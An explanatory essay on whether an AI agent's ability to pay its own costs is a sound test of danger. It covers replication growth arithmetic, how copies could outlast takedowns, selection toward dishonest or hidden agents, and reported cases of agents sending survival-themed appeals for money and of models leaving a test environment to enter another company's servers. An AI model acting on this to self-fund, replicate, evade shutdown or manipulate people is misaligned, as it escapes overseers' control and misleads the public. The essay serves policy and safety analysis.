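# Self-funding as a test for dangerous AI agents: harmless bots and subsidized agents as counterexamples

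## What a self-funding test measures, and the two kinds of case against it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a payment account. For nearly all agents, a company or a user pays for the model, the servers and the outside services it uses. Since at least 2023, researchers and AI companies have also studied the possibility of agents that would earn their own money, rent computers with it and keep running, perhaps in many copies, after the people who started them had lost interest or lost control.

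One proposal that grew out of this work treats an agent as dangerous if it can pay its own way and as an ordinary tool if it can't. This is a resource test, meaning a rule that classes agents by whether they obtain their own money or computing power. The main alternative is the capability test, which classes agents by what they can do, such as breaking into networks. Two kinds of case count against the resource test. Some programs cover their costs and harm almost nobody, and some agents do serious damage while a company, a government or a private backer pays all their bills.

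### When income covers cost

An agent's operating cost is everything it takes to keep the agent running. An agent is self-funding if its own expected income covers that cost over a stated period. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a study of AI systems that could sustain themselves without human involvement, write the condition as an inequality. With single letters for the five costs, it reads:

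$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq M + T + S + F + W$$

*R* is the agent's total revenue over the chosen period, such as a day or a week. 𝔼 denotes the expected value, an average over good and bad outcomes, so a trading agent that loses money this week may still meet the condition. The right-hand side is the operating cost. *M* is the cost of inference, or running the model. *T* covers outside tools and paid software interfaces, *S* covers rented servers and storage, and *F* covers fees on cryptocurrency transfers. *W* is the money wasted on failed attempts, which can be large. If an attempt at a job costs $2 and the agent succeeds one time in five, each finished job has to bring in $10.

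Qu and colleagues cite a system, MiniMax M2.5, whose developer reports a running cost of roughly a dollar an hour under certain configurations. An agent running continuously at that price, with no other expenses, has to earn about $24 a day to fund itself. Suppose a small script that posts jokes costs $0.50 a day to run. One dollar in tips covers two days, so the script is self-funding. Suppose also that a powerful agent can break into company networks and costs $500 a day, but earns nothing because a backer pays for it. That agent falls $500 a day short of funding itself. A regulator relying on this test would stop the harmless script and allow the dangerous agent.

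The example is artificial, but the formula itself favors agents that are cheap to run, because an agent passes by covering its own cost. The cheapest programs also tend to be the least capable. Passing depends on prices as much as on skill. Qu and colleagues note that inference is getting cheaper quickly, so an agent that fails one year can pass the next without any change in its abilities.

Few real figures are available. Qu and colleagues cite one builder's report of an agent that generated and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week, but they don't give its operating cost. At a dollar an hour, running it for a week would cost $168, leaving $32 before any tool or server charges. At two dollars an hour, it would have lost money. They also say that the field lacks comprehensive benchmarks that measure revenue and operating cost together. Anyone applying the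 test now would mostly have revenue figures without matching costs.

It is also easy to mistake spending for earning. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent that runs on a public blockchain and whose bills a patron used to pay. In a later extension, the blockchain program takes a charge every cycle from an account derived from the agent's own cryptographic key, and it rejects the cycle if the balance falls below a floor. An inspector who checked only which account paid the bills would wrongly conclude that the agent supports itself, since the charges come out of its own wallet and an empty wallet halts it. The designers say that their system does not yet have an agent that also earns its keep.

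It is also not always clear what counts as income. Tips from five hundred strangers would ordinarily count, but one enthusiast who tips the agent $500 every day is effectively a sponsor. That agent is better described as subsidized, meaning that someone else pays all or most of its operating cost. Qu and colleagues require that an agent get by "without a fixed human sponsor", but they don't specify how varied the payers must be. Stolen computing power also complicates the test. An agent running on hijacked servers has almost no cloud bill because the victim, who is not a sponsor in the usual sense, pays it. The agent could therefore satisfy the inequality with hardly any revenue.

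### Where resource tests come from

The idea has a traceable origin in the evaluation of language models. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, wrote for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They introduced "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, as a name for a cluster of four abilities. A system has ARA to the extent that it can, without help:

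- make money, for instance through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy has failed and switch to another.

Kinniment and colleagues worried that nobody could set an upper limit on what such a system might do. Once copies can multiply outside human control, an assessor has to consider what thousands or millions of them could do over years. Even crude activities such as ransomware, blackmail or paying people to commit crimes could do great harm at that scale. For the same reason, the researchers did not require that the system be able to escape from its developer. They wanted the threshold to apply to a model whose weights somebody had already leaked or stolen.

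ARA is a capability, which a system can have without using it, and earning money is only one of its four abilities. A resource test that checks only whether income covers cost therefore leaves out much of the idea. Kinniment and colleagues also expected these abilities to strengthen systems that people deliberately deploy to cause harm, so they did not limit the danger to agents without backers.

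Their experiments, the founding study of agents that might support themselves, barely tested whether agents could earn money. They built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude models of the time and ran each on twelve tasks, from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a phishing attack on a consenting student (with the emails intercepted). The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and the evaluators judged them far from capable of ARA, while warning that this gave little assurance about the next generation of models. Agents have improved a great deal since, but the design of the tasks has lasted. One task was to set up a working Bitcoin wallet, but none required the agent to make a profit, and for most tasks the evaluators supplied the necessary accounts, in one case with a debit card.

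In May 2024 Google made a similar idea company policy in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a set of rules for handling severe risks from its most advanced models. The framework listed "Autonomy level 1" among its critical capability levels, the thresholds at which a model may pose heightened risk unless the company takes precautions. A model reached this level if it could expand its "effective capacity in the world" by acquiring resources autonomously and using them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". Google reasoned that such a model's activity could grow a great deal without being "hindered by resource constraints". Although the threshold concerned models that supply themselves, Google added that the activity might be especially hard to contain if the model had the support of "well-equipped bad actors".

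Google planned to test its models at regular intervals of computing power and fine-tuning, to get a warning before a model reached this level. If the warning came before suitable safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or add further protocols.

Google soon dropped the autonomy domain, in a footnote to the second version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Google explained there that a section on misalignment now covered most of the advanced risk, and that its threat models suggested the risk of misuse called for no heightened safeguards at deployment and only fairly modest security for the model's weights. Google DeepMind's accompanying post, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), said that the first version had dealt mainly with misuse and that the new one also addressed the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control.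 The new version defined two levels of "instrumental reasoning" at which a model might be able to do this.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) has no level for resource acquisition. The closest is its threshold for "stealth and situational awareness", which a model reaches when it understands its own circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control. The framework also has levels for models that speed up or automate AI research. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Google's safety report on its newest model, in which the company says it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the stealth threshold.

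This history is some evidence against resource tests, since the company that wrote the clearest one replaced it within nine months with a question about evading control. But the footnote reports what the threat models suggested without describing them, and it claims only that other parts of the policy covered most of the risk, not that self-supplying models turned out to be safe.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

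A condition is *sufficient* for danger if every agent that meets it is dangerous, and *necessary* if every dangerous agent meets it. A condition is often one without being the other. Being a dog is sufficient but not necessary for being a mammal, while fuel is necessary for a petrol engine to run but not sufficient, since the engine may be broken.

If the joke-posting script covers its costs and hurts nobody, self-funding is not sufficient for danger. Nor is it necessary if a subsidized agent can do serious harm, in which case failing to break even does not guarantee safety. The two objections need separate answers, because showing that profitable bots are more worrying than they look would not address subsidized agents.

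| | Does little harm | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-funding** | A $0.50-a-day script that lives on tips | A profit-seeking agent that drifts into phishing because it pays better |
| **Subsidized** | An office assistant that sorts invoices at its employer's expense | The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 |

The evidence for the four cells is uneven. Office assistants are widely used. The Slovenian report *Prepameten model umetne inteligence* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models left a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and entered the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The phishing agent, the only cell where the resource test gives a true alarm, is a forecast and for now the most speculative of the four. Qu and colleagues argue that a system optimising for steady revenue may find illicit work more lucrative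 than honest work, even if its developer launched it for a harmless purpose. They point to existing uses of language models in spam and phishing, but they offer no case of a self-funded agent that turned to illicit work by itself.

Requiring a larger surplus or counting subsidies as income would not repair the test. If the rule applied only to agents with a surplus of $10,000 a month, it would correctly exclude the joke-poster but still miss every subsidized intruder. If a sponsor's payments counted as income, the intruder would meet the break-even condition, but so would the invoice-sorter and every other agent in operation, because somebody pays the bills of any agent that keeps running. The rule would then class all agents as dangerous.

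A better repair is to ask whether the agent *could* cover its costs without its sponsor, which is closer to what Kinniment and colleagues had in mind. Some subsidized agents would then count as dangerous, since a system able to break into networks could presumably extort money from the networks' owners. This weakens the necessity objection but doesn't remove it, because some dangerous skills earn little and an agent can cost far more to run than its crimes would bring in. An agent's accounts can show whether it does break even, but finding out whether it could requires the same sort of evaluation as a capability test.

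### Definition, indicator, trigger

How much the counterexamples weaken the test depends on what the test is for. People who connect self-funding with danger may mean it as a definition of danger, a rough sign of it, or a legal threshold at which duties begin.

A definition has to fit every clear case, so a single harmless agent that funds itself, or a single dangerous agent that is subsidized, is enough to refute self-funding as a definition of dangerous agents. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that self-funding defines one kind of danger, that of an agent nobody can switch off by cutting its budget. Even that claim needs something beyond money, since Qu and colleagues point out that an agent with plenty of money stops when its hosting company shuts down the server.

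Self-funding can be a useful indicator of danger despite many exceptions, as long as self-funding agents are more likely to be dangerous than subsidized ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of 100 self-funding agents are dangerous, and 9 of 900 subsidized ones. A self-funding agent is then five times as likely to be dangerous (5 per cent against 1 per cent), so an inspector short of time would do well to use the test. But an inspector who used nothing else would miss 9 of the 14 dangerous agents and investigate 95 harmless ones. Nobody has the true numbers. Kinniment and colleagues proposed ARA roughly as an indicator of this kind, to be measured and forecast so that developers could plan their security and monitoring.

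A legal trigger falls somewhere between the two. Lawmakers accept rules that get some borderline cases wrong if the rules are easy to check and the errors are tolerable. For example, countries set a voting age even though some sixteen-year-olds would vote more wisely than some adults. A few odd cases are therefore no objection to a trigger, but a large class of errors is, especially if it includes the worst cases. Another objection is that people can evade the rule. The resource test has this weakness as a trigger, though not as a mere indicator, because the agent's owner controls the accounts. An owner who wanted to stay below the threshold could move the agent's earnings into a company account every night and pay the bills from there.

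A developer can blur the line in this way without acting in bad faith. Qu and colleagues expect two such arrangements to appear earlier than fully independent copies, since both make money for the developer. In one, all the copies of an agent pay into and draw on a single wallet that the developer set up. In the other, each copy keeps its own wallet and passes a share of its surplus to the developer. Under the shared wallet, the earnings of the other copies cover the losses of a copy that loses money, so whether that copy counts as self-funding depends on whether the law applies the test to each copy or to the group.

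## The case for treating self-funding as the danger line

Someone pays the bills for nearly every AI agent. If the agent starts sending fraudulent emails, that person or company can cancel a card or close an account, and usually has good reason to, because the charges keep coming and the victims know whom to sue. People who draw the danger line at self-funding do so because an agent that pays its own bills has no outside payer who can switch it off.

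Self-funding lets an agent keep running when everybody neglects it. Suppose a man sets up two agents and then dies. One runs on his credit card and stops when the bank closes his account. The other pays for its server with its own freelance earnings and keeps running until somebody finds it and shuts it down.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a paper on agents that outlive the people they work for, describes a kind of agent that is harder to stop. It runs on a decentralised computing network and keeps its cryptographic keys in sealed hardware that even the person who deployed it cannot open. When its money runs out it "only goes bankrupt", and anybody can restart it by sending it a small sum. This makes ownerless agents more worrying, but it also counts a little against the resource test, because a stranger's gift works as well as earnings and the agent's durability comes from the network.

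Liability law also depends on finding someone responsible for the agent. Qu and colleagues note that courts generally attribute the harm an AI system does to its developers, deployers or operators, and that the threat of a lawsuit deters only if some owner remains identifiable and accountable. An agent that has run alone for two years, changing its methods and making copies of itself, may behave so differently from what its developer launched that nobody can trace the harm back to the developer. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, a position paper on an open-source agent called Automaton, adds that the European Union's AI Act assumes a human provider or deployer whom the authorities can hold to account.

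The claim is about whether an agent is stoppable, meaning that some identifiable party could halt it and would do so if it did harm. Whoever pays for the agent is usually the party most likely to meet both conditions. Self-funding removes the payer, and whoever remains (a hosting company, a model provider, the police) has to notice the agent and then decide that stopping it is worth the trouble.

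### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues arrange agents on a scale of four levels, each adding something to the level below it.

| Level | What the agent can do | How somebody stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sponsor-bound | Uses tools and carries out long tasks on accounts, servers and money that a sponsor supplies | End the process or revoke its credentials |
| 2. Self-funded | Holds and spends its own money, and expects to cover its costs | Shut down the one server or account it runs on |
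| 3. Replicating | Rents new servers, moves its keys and memory there and resumes work without help | Remove copies faster than it makes them |
| 4. Adaptive | Also tests and installs changes to its own strategy, tools and code | No single organisation can; several would have to act together |

Qu and colleagues think such agents are possible in the near term, but even they do not claim that money is enough. An agent at level 2 still depends on a single host, or on an account that requires someone's identity, and the company that provides either one can stop the agent.

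A defender of the test can accept this and still want the line at level 2, with self-funding as a warning somewhat before the danger itself. Level 2 is the last level at which one company's decision is sure to stop the agent, and an agent that has saved up a surplus can buy the extra servers that take it to level 3. If the authorities start paying attention only after an agent has spread over many hosts, they are too late.

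The warning depends on agents climbing the scale in order, but they don't have to. A sponsor can pay for a hundred copies of an agent that earns nothing. Some hosting companies also offer free servers that may be good enough for a small agent, so it could start copying itself before it had any income. The host's power at level 2 is also less certain than the table suggests, because the host has to pick the agent out from its other customers. An agent that does no visible harm looks like any other web application that sends requests to a language model, and it may also pay its bills on time.

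### Growth from a small surplus

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that the danger depends on whether an agent can pay for its own computing. If a graphics processor able to run the agent rents for $1 an hour, the agent must earn $1 an hour, continuously and without help. If it can, Segerie expected something like exponential growth. He thought the number of copies would probably level off, leaving something like an endemic virus, always present somewhere and very hard to eradicate.

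An agent that earns $1 an hour and spends $1 an hour survives but never copies itself. It needs a surplus to do that, though a small one is enough. In an invented example, a copy earns $30 a day and costs $24 a day to run, which is Segerie's dollar an hour. Setting up a new copy costs $60, including its starting cash. The $6 daily surplus pays for a new copy every ten days, or 0.1 new copies per copy per day.

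The general formula is

$$g = \frac{r - c}{k} - d$$

where *r* is what a copy earns in a day, *c* is what it costs to run, *k* is the cost of setting up a new copy, and *g* is the resulting daily growth rate. The last term, *d*, is the takedown rate, the share of running copies that hosts, police or anyone else shut down each day. With no takedowns, *g* is 6 ÷ 60, or 0.1 a day. A population growing at that rate doubles every 0.693 ÷ 0.1 days, or about once a week. One copy becomes about 20 in a month, 400 in two months and 8,100 in three.

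A takedown rate of 0.1 a day cancels the growth exactly. At that rate the average copy lasts ten days and saves $60, enough for one successor, so in epidemiological terms its reproduction number is one. If the authorities remove only 0.05 a day, the population still doubles every two weeks, and at 0.15 it halves every two weeks. Qu and colleagues state the same condition for level 3, where an agent's line persists once it starts new copies faster than others remove them.

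Early takedowns do more good than late ones. Suppose that, at random, each copy of an agent makes new copies at a rate of 0.1 a day and is taken down at a rate of 0.05 a day. A line that starts from one copy then has an even chance of dying out, compared with about one chance in a thousand for a line that has reached ten copies. This is probably the best argument for acting on agents that have just begun to fund themselves, since a regulator who waits for visible harm may face hundreds of copies instead of one.

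The formula is also very sensitive to prices, because growth depends on the small difference between earnings and running cost. If earnings fall by a fifth, from $30 to $24, growth stops even with no takedowns. If the running cost halves to $12, the surplus triples and the authorities need to remove 30% of the copies a day to keep the population level.

The example unrealistically assumes that every copy earns as much as the one before. By the end of the third month, those 8,100 copies would need to find about $243,000 of paid work every day, and they would be competing with each other for it. The number of copies would probably level off, as Segerie describes, but it could do so at a few dozen or a great many.

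### Copying a few text files

The original account of ARA, by Kinniment and colleagues, included a model's ability to install its own weights on new machines. That is difficult, since the files are huge and developers guard them. *Personality Self-Replicators* (March 2026) describes agents that skip this step. They run on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that connects a language model to tools and keeps it working on long tasks. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, hold everything that distinguishes one such agent from another. The rest of the program is free to download, and the agent calls the model over the internet. The essay estimates that a large model's weights take up roughly a terabyte, 20 million times the size of those text files.

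A new copy costs an agent like this little more than the starting cash. If *k* in the example falls from $60 to $12, the growth rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 a day and the population doubles in under a day and a half. One commenter on the essay expected agents to split their money among many copies. Today's agents are bad at holding on to money, so a parent that starts a hundred copies with a little cash each is more likely to have some survive than one that puts everything into a single copy.

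The essay's author expects harm on the scale of computer viruses and considers the threat much less severe than a model that escapes with its weights. The likely damage is cryptocurrency scams, phishing, spam and wasted computing power. Viruses do not endanger civilisation, but they waste people's money and time, erode trust, and can be hard to eradicate. In 2021 police forces from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to shut down the malicious software Emotet, but within a year it was spreading again.

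The author lists four ways to shut such agents down. Hosting companies can close their servers, model providers can refuse their requests, payment services can cut off their money, and security researchers can exploit flaws in the software that runs them. An agent may be able to work around any of these, and closing its servers is much harder if it runs on a distributed system that no single company operates. Self-funding by itself leaves all four available, but it removes the sponsor, who could have stopped the agent without them.

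Copying text files instead of weights also leaves every copy dependent on somebody else's model. When the essay appeared, only a few companies sold models good enough to keep an agent going over long tasks, and freely downloadable models lagged behind. Those companies therefore had a powerful means of stopping the agents. This was a major reason the author, in a reply to a reader, put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20 per cent, excluding scams that people start themselves. The author expected this protection to weaken as freely downloadable models improved, because an agent running on one needs no company's permission.

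### How a harmless earner might turn harmful

None of this explains why a self-funding agent would be dangerous rather than just hard to get rid of. Scripts that fund themselves with tips for their jokes could double in number every week and still be only a nuisance. The case for the test therefore needs a reason to expect harmless self-funding agents to become dangerous.

One reason is that crime may pay better than legal work, and a profit-seeking agent could find this out. Qu and colleagues add that ordinary malicious software does what its author wrote, while an agent can try a fraud, see how it went and refine the next attempt. They think that training a model to respect the law and ethical limits can make a drift into crime much less likely, but they doubt that it can rule it out over a long deployment with a constant financial incentive to break those limits.

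Copies that earn more leave more successors, so the population can drift toward dishonesty even if nobody intends it and no individual agent becomes dishonest. In the invented example, if honest copies earn $30 a day and dishonest ones $42, the honest copies grow at a rate of 0.1 a day and the dishonest ones at 0.3. If one copy in a hundred is dishonest at the start, about four in five are dishonest a month later.

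The outcome depends on which agents the authorities target. If they remove an extra 0.2 of the dishonest copies a day, those copies lose their growth advantage. If they remove 0.1 of all self-funding agents a day, the honest population stops growing while the dishonest one still grows at 0.2 a day. A resource test that treats all self-funding agents the same could therefore leave dishonest agents dominant. This is a serious problem for the test as an enforcement rule, even if its defenders are right about growth.

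A second worry is survival pressure. Automaton's designers built it so that an agent that cannot pay its costs stops running, and gave it written rules that forbid harm and require honest work. COAI Research doubts that an agent nearly out of money would follow those rules, because an agent that can apply words like "harm" and "deception" to new situations can also interpret them in its own favour. COAI Research concedes that current versions probably can't do serious harm, and its argument rests on research into other AI systems, not on observations of Automaton.

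Takedowns also create selection pressure, because the copies that remain are the ones nobody found. Segerie points to a simulation of evolution in which organisms avoided elimination by playing dead. A reader of *Personality Self-Replicators* compared half-hearted enforcement to an unfinished course of antibiotics and advised against any measure that would reduce a population of these agents without eliminating it. This advice is plausible if the remaining agents survived because of a trait they can pass on, such as a habit of hiding, but if they survived by luck, reducing their numbers only helps.

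People disagree about how fast selection would work. One critic of Segerie's post called the argument from natural selection fairly weak. Segerie agreed that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design, but said he had not relied on evolution alone. He argued that programmers who want useful agents would keep making models smaller, cheaper and easier to run, which would also help agents that nobody controls. *Personality Self-Replicators* adds that these agents, unlike viruses, can redesign themselves on purpose, but notes that many evolutionary lines go extinct. Running systems provide a little evidence. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* cites a study of Spore.fun, a platform where agents issue cryptocurrency tokens to pay for themselves and breed successors. In the study, some lines survived, others died out, and their behaviour diverged.

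The most convincing reason to watch a harmless self-funding agent is that somebody, or the agent itself, can replace its model. An agent built on text files can switch models while keeping its accounts, savings and instructions. If it switched between March and October, a March evaluation that found it incapable of anything worse than spam would not cover the system running in October. Income makes the switch easier because the agent can buy access to a better model. The worry about the joke-posting script is therefore what its money and servers might be used to run in a year.

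This argument has limits too. A subsidized agent can switch models just as easily, and its sponsor may have far more money to spend. The company that sells the stronger model also has some control over how customers use it. And today's best models don't seem prone to start earning money on their own initiative. One reader of the essay, who was running an OpenClaw agent for research, found it annoyingly passive because it kept stopping to ask for permission. That is one user's experience, and it is weak evidence about models whose safety training someone has deliberately removed.

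### The competition objection

Some critics of Segerie's post said that ARA was first proposed as a benchmark, not a threat model. Another reader objected that any agent able to make a profit on its own could make one for a company first. The company would rent more computers, run more copies and let the agent handle some of the expansion, while keeping the power to shut down copies that malfunction. The reader called this "non-autonomous replication and adaptation" and thought it might already be happening. Companies would keep adding copies until the price of the work fell, or the price of computing power rose, so far that another copy would make no profit.

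In the example, the agent earns $30 a day and spends $24, which gives every firm that can rent a server a reason to compete. Once competition has brought earnings down to $24, the free-living agent has no surplus to fund growth, and any takedowns at all will eventually wipe it out. In a competitive market for honest work, earnings may fall further, because a large firm can negotiate discounts and run its machines more efficiently. If the firm's cost is $20 a day and the price of the work settles there, an agent paying $24 loses $4 every day.

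Qu and colleagues answer a simpler version of this objection, that agents will cost more to run than they can earn. They accept that this is true for now and helps explain why no fully independent agent exists. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark built from real freelance projects, in which even the best agents completed only about 2.5 per cent of the jobs. Agents have improved since, so the figure is more useful as a baseline than as a measure of current ability. But Qu and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't have to be profitable everywhere or all the time. It can support itself with one narrow kind of work, or run only when work is available.

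A fair reply is that agents could survive in niches. Firms ignore some small markets, since a job worth $10 a day may not justify a manager's attention. An agent without an owner has no shareholders expecting a return, so it can stay in a market that a firm would leave. But a niche too small to attract firms is also too small to support thousands of copies. An agent there could more easily survive, and perhaps remain a nuisance, than grow exponentially.

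Crime is a stronger reply. Law-abiding firms do not compete to run phishing schemes, so their competition does not drive down the returns. An agent that steals its computing power also avoids the cost that the whole argument depends on. A criminal agent does compete with human criminals, who can run agents of their own, and it attracts more police attention than a freelance web designer. Still, if honest markets leave no surplus and criminal ones do, most agents that survive without sponsors will be criminals. This is a mixed result for the resource test, because the few self-funding agents that survive would be worth worrying about, but an investigator could look for their crimes directly instead of auditing their accounts.

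Qu and colleagues also expect falling costs to make more kinds of work profitable. This is the weakest of the replies, because cheaper computing helps the firms as much as the independent agent, and the firms will pass the saving on in lower prices. The agent benefits only while prices lag behind costs, or where its income doesn't depend on what firms charge, as with donations, theft or a popular token. If the agent relies heavily on donations, it again becomes hard to tell a customer from a sponsor.

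Qu and colleagues finally argue that a small number of self-sustaining agents could still matter, as early malicious software and botnets did when they too seemed marginal. That is true, but it gives up the exponential part of their argument. The danger also depends on what those few agents can do, since a dozen ownerless copies that design logos for small businesses are no threat however long they last. The reader who raised the competition objection was not reassured either. Agents that replicate for a company would have managers with legal authority over them, but there would be no red line for deciding when to stop them. Most copies would be working for somebody who wanted more of them long before any agent lived on its own earnings.

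## Self-funding bots that do little harm

In 2025 and 2026, people started several kinds of bot, hoping they would earn enough to cover their running costs. The first objection to the resource test has so far rested on an invented script that posts jokes, and these bots are real cases to consider alongside it. The relevant facts about each bot are what it earned, what it cost to run, who paid the difference and whom it hurt.

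### Agents looking for work

iLands is a platform where anyone can set up an AI agent with a name, an avatar and a personality, without writing code. PawLogic, a company that Kaixin Tang founded in 2025, launched it in late July 2026. Each agent holds a balance of tokens, the platform's internal credit, and uses some up whenever it reasons, sends a message or works with a tool. An agent that runs out goes dormant but keeps its history and its assets, according to PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026). To keep going, an agent needs its owner to buy more tokens, or it has to earn some by selling its services.

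The running costs are low. Ernie Smith (2026), a freelance writer, reposted figures that Tang had published. A thousand tokens represent about $1 of computing. The roughly 27,000 agents then on the platform were spending an average of about 230 tokens, or 23 cents, a day. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, enough for two to six weeks at that rate. After that, an average agent needs about $84 a year, which three or four jobs at $25 would cover.

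Very few agents seem to manage even that. Tang told the journal *Nature* that users still buy about 80 per cent of the agents' tokens, according to the business news site Inc. Russia, so the agents' earnings can cover at most the other fifth. If both of Tang's figures hold, the average agent earns at most 5 cents a day, or about $17 a year, which is less than one $20 job pays. Tang also wrote that PawLogic itself was "covering a lot of that cost". As a group, then, these agents are subsidized.

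When Tang published the figures, only 173 of the 27,000 agents had run out of tokens and gone dormant. Since the agents sell almost nothing, either somebody else is paying to keep them running or most of them haven't yet used up their starting balance. Some agents also support each other. iLands' website, *The User-Generated Agent Network*, features an agent that co-founded a mutual-aid network for abandoned agents, with a public ledger for every token. This is another subsidy, and users probably pay for most of it, since they buy most of the tokens.

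The best-known exception is an agent named Pip. On 9 September 2026 it emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge and Google DeepMind, to ask for small paid jobs such as making portraits or doing online research. It told him its remaining funds would last about two and a half months, after which it would go dormant. Shevlin posted the email on X, where a reader offered Pip $20 of work. A day later somebody else paid it $50 to describe what existing as an AI agent is like. The Greek business site Newmoney, which reported the story, gives iLands' own account as its source for the payments.

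At the average rate of spending, $70 keeps an agent running for about 300 days. If Pip spends like other agents and iLands credits it with the whole sum, it passes the break-even test over most of a year. But Pip received the money because a well-known philosopher had publicised the email. The website lists another agent, Zack Addy, as the earliest verified earner of US dollars in its records. Zack Addy had written to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who also shared the letter. Few agents can fund themselves this way, because such letters become less interesting as more are sent.

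Other sales on the website look more like ordinary trade. One agent earned $25 for a researched history of a railway tunnel, and another won a $105 contract to make a business easier to find online. Others sold a bassline for $25, a game adventure for $20 and the rights to two songs for $100. These five sales, the only ones among the 20 featured agents for which the website gives an amount, total $275. On 23 October 2026 the platform had 77,508 active agents. If each was still spending 23 cents a day, they were using nearly $18,000 of computing daily. The featured agents are a company's showcase, and other agents may have earned money too, but $275 is far below that estimate for a single day.

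Some agents in a population this large will cover their costs by luck. Suppose that each of 80,000 agents has a one in a thousand chance of landing a $25 job in the next three months. About 80 of them will land one and show a profit, because three months at 23 cents a day costs about $21. But each agent's expected income for the quarter was only 2.5 cents. Self-funding is defined by expected income, so none of the 80 qualifies, although an inspector who went through the accounts afterwards would count them all.

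### What the emails cost other people

The agents looked for customers by emailing strangers. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness, told Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, that he had counted roughly 40 emails from iLands agents in a week, most of them asking for a donation or offering work for pay. He later told *Nature* of more than 50. Koebler received offers to fact-check an article for $20 and to describe what exposed surveillance cameras were showing, and an email from an agent that wanted payment for explaining what an AI agent is.

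Smith received more than a dozen pitches from bots in three days, most of them offering to do his research for around $25. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), he objected to the volume and, as a freelancer himself, to bots competing for the work he lives on. They probably took little of it, given how little the agents sell, but the complaint would be serious if they became good at the job.

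Some of the messages also appealed to the reader's sympathy. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, described an agent named Yun, which wrote that its service had had no orders in 26 days and that looking for work was "a survival mechanic". Yun's profile picture appeared to show a preteen child. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was offered a portrait for $20 and told that the money would help the agent survive. An agent also asked Ord to pay for its continued existence, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own*.

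Appeals of this kind are misleading even when the agent says it is an AI, as these did. An iLands agent that runs out of money enters what Tang calls a recoverable state, and a later payment restarts it with its memory intact. A reader who knows only that the agent needs $20 to "survive" may well think that refusing will destroy something. Pip was less misleading, since it told Shevlin that it would go dormant.

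One request could have done more serious damage. An agent emailed Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, to ask for his data on possibly fraudulent research papers, which it wanted for a project of its own. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026), which draws on *Nature*'s article of 25 September, reports that the agent identified itself as AI and promised not to share the data. Barnett refused because the data was sensitive and he didn't know where it would end up. The accusations in the data could ruin careers if they leaked. The agent didn't ask for money, so the episode wouldn't appear in its accounts.

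Most of the harm here is a small loss of time for each of many people, and the total can easily be worth more than the agent earns. Suppose an agent has to send 1,000 emails to win one $20 job, and each email takes a stranger half a minute to open and delete. The agent comfortably passes the break-even test, because the job covers nearly three months of its running costs, but it uses up more than eight hours of other people's time.

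On iLands, though, most of the nuisance probably came from agents that fail the self-funding test. An agent with money has less reason to email strangers, and Koebler reports that a common subject of the emails was the agents' failure to make money. A regulator who used this test would examine Pip, which had two paying customers, and pass over Yun, which had none.

The nuisance also had an obvious remedy, because PawLogic runs the platform and is responsible for it. Tang apologised to Sebo, said that a review had found no instruction from the platform and no human orchestration behind the emails, and added an unsubscribe option for every recipient. His explanation is plausible, since an agent with a shrinking balance and an email account can start asking for money without being told to, but PawLogic chose to give it both. The company was also considering limits on how many messages agents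 could send. Its co-founder Lijin Chen conceded that the company couldn't guarantee that an agent would never behave maliciously, especially when users try to provoke it.

### Five dollars in a day

In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier published an email from an agent with a more exact financial goal. The agent introduced itself as an autonomous instance of Claude, Anthropic's model. It had received a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet containing $4.75 for transaction fees, a metered budget for the model, and 24 hours to bring the wallet up to $10. Its three rules were not to borrow its operator's identity, not to forge documents or get around identity checks, and not to claim to be human if somebody sincerely asked. It set up its own mail server and wrote to Schneier from there.

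The agent had to gain $5.25 to reach its target, which would have more than doubled the money in its wallet in a day. Judged by the wallet alone, that would be a spectacular rate of profit, but the server and the model weren't paid for from the wallet. If the model cost a dollar an hour, or $24 for the day, even a successful agent would have left its operator nearly $19 worse off, before the server bill. It was therefore a subsidized agent with a short deadline, and the harm to Schneier was an odd email that he turned into a blog post.

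The experiment is an inexpensive way to find out how an agent behaves when it needs money quickly, and the three rules suggest that the operator had thought about how it might cheat. It provides little evidence about whether an agent can support itself, because the operator didn't pay the model's bill from the wallet.

### Trading agents and the people who buy their tokens

A trading bot doesn't have to find customers, so trading looks like an easier way to cover costs than writing to philosophers. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) studied AI agents that invest in decentralised finance, meaning trading and lending run by programs on public blockchains. Among about 1,900 cryptocurrency projects labelled as AI, they found 1,035 that offered some kind of trading or investment agent. They chose 10 of these for closer study, favouring large projects and a range of strategies,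 and don't claim that the ten are representative.

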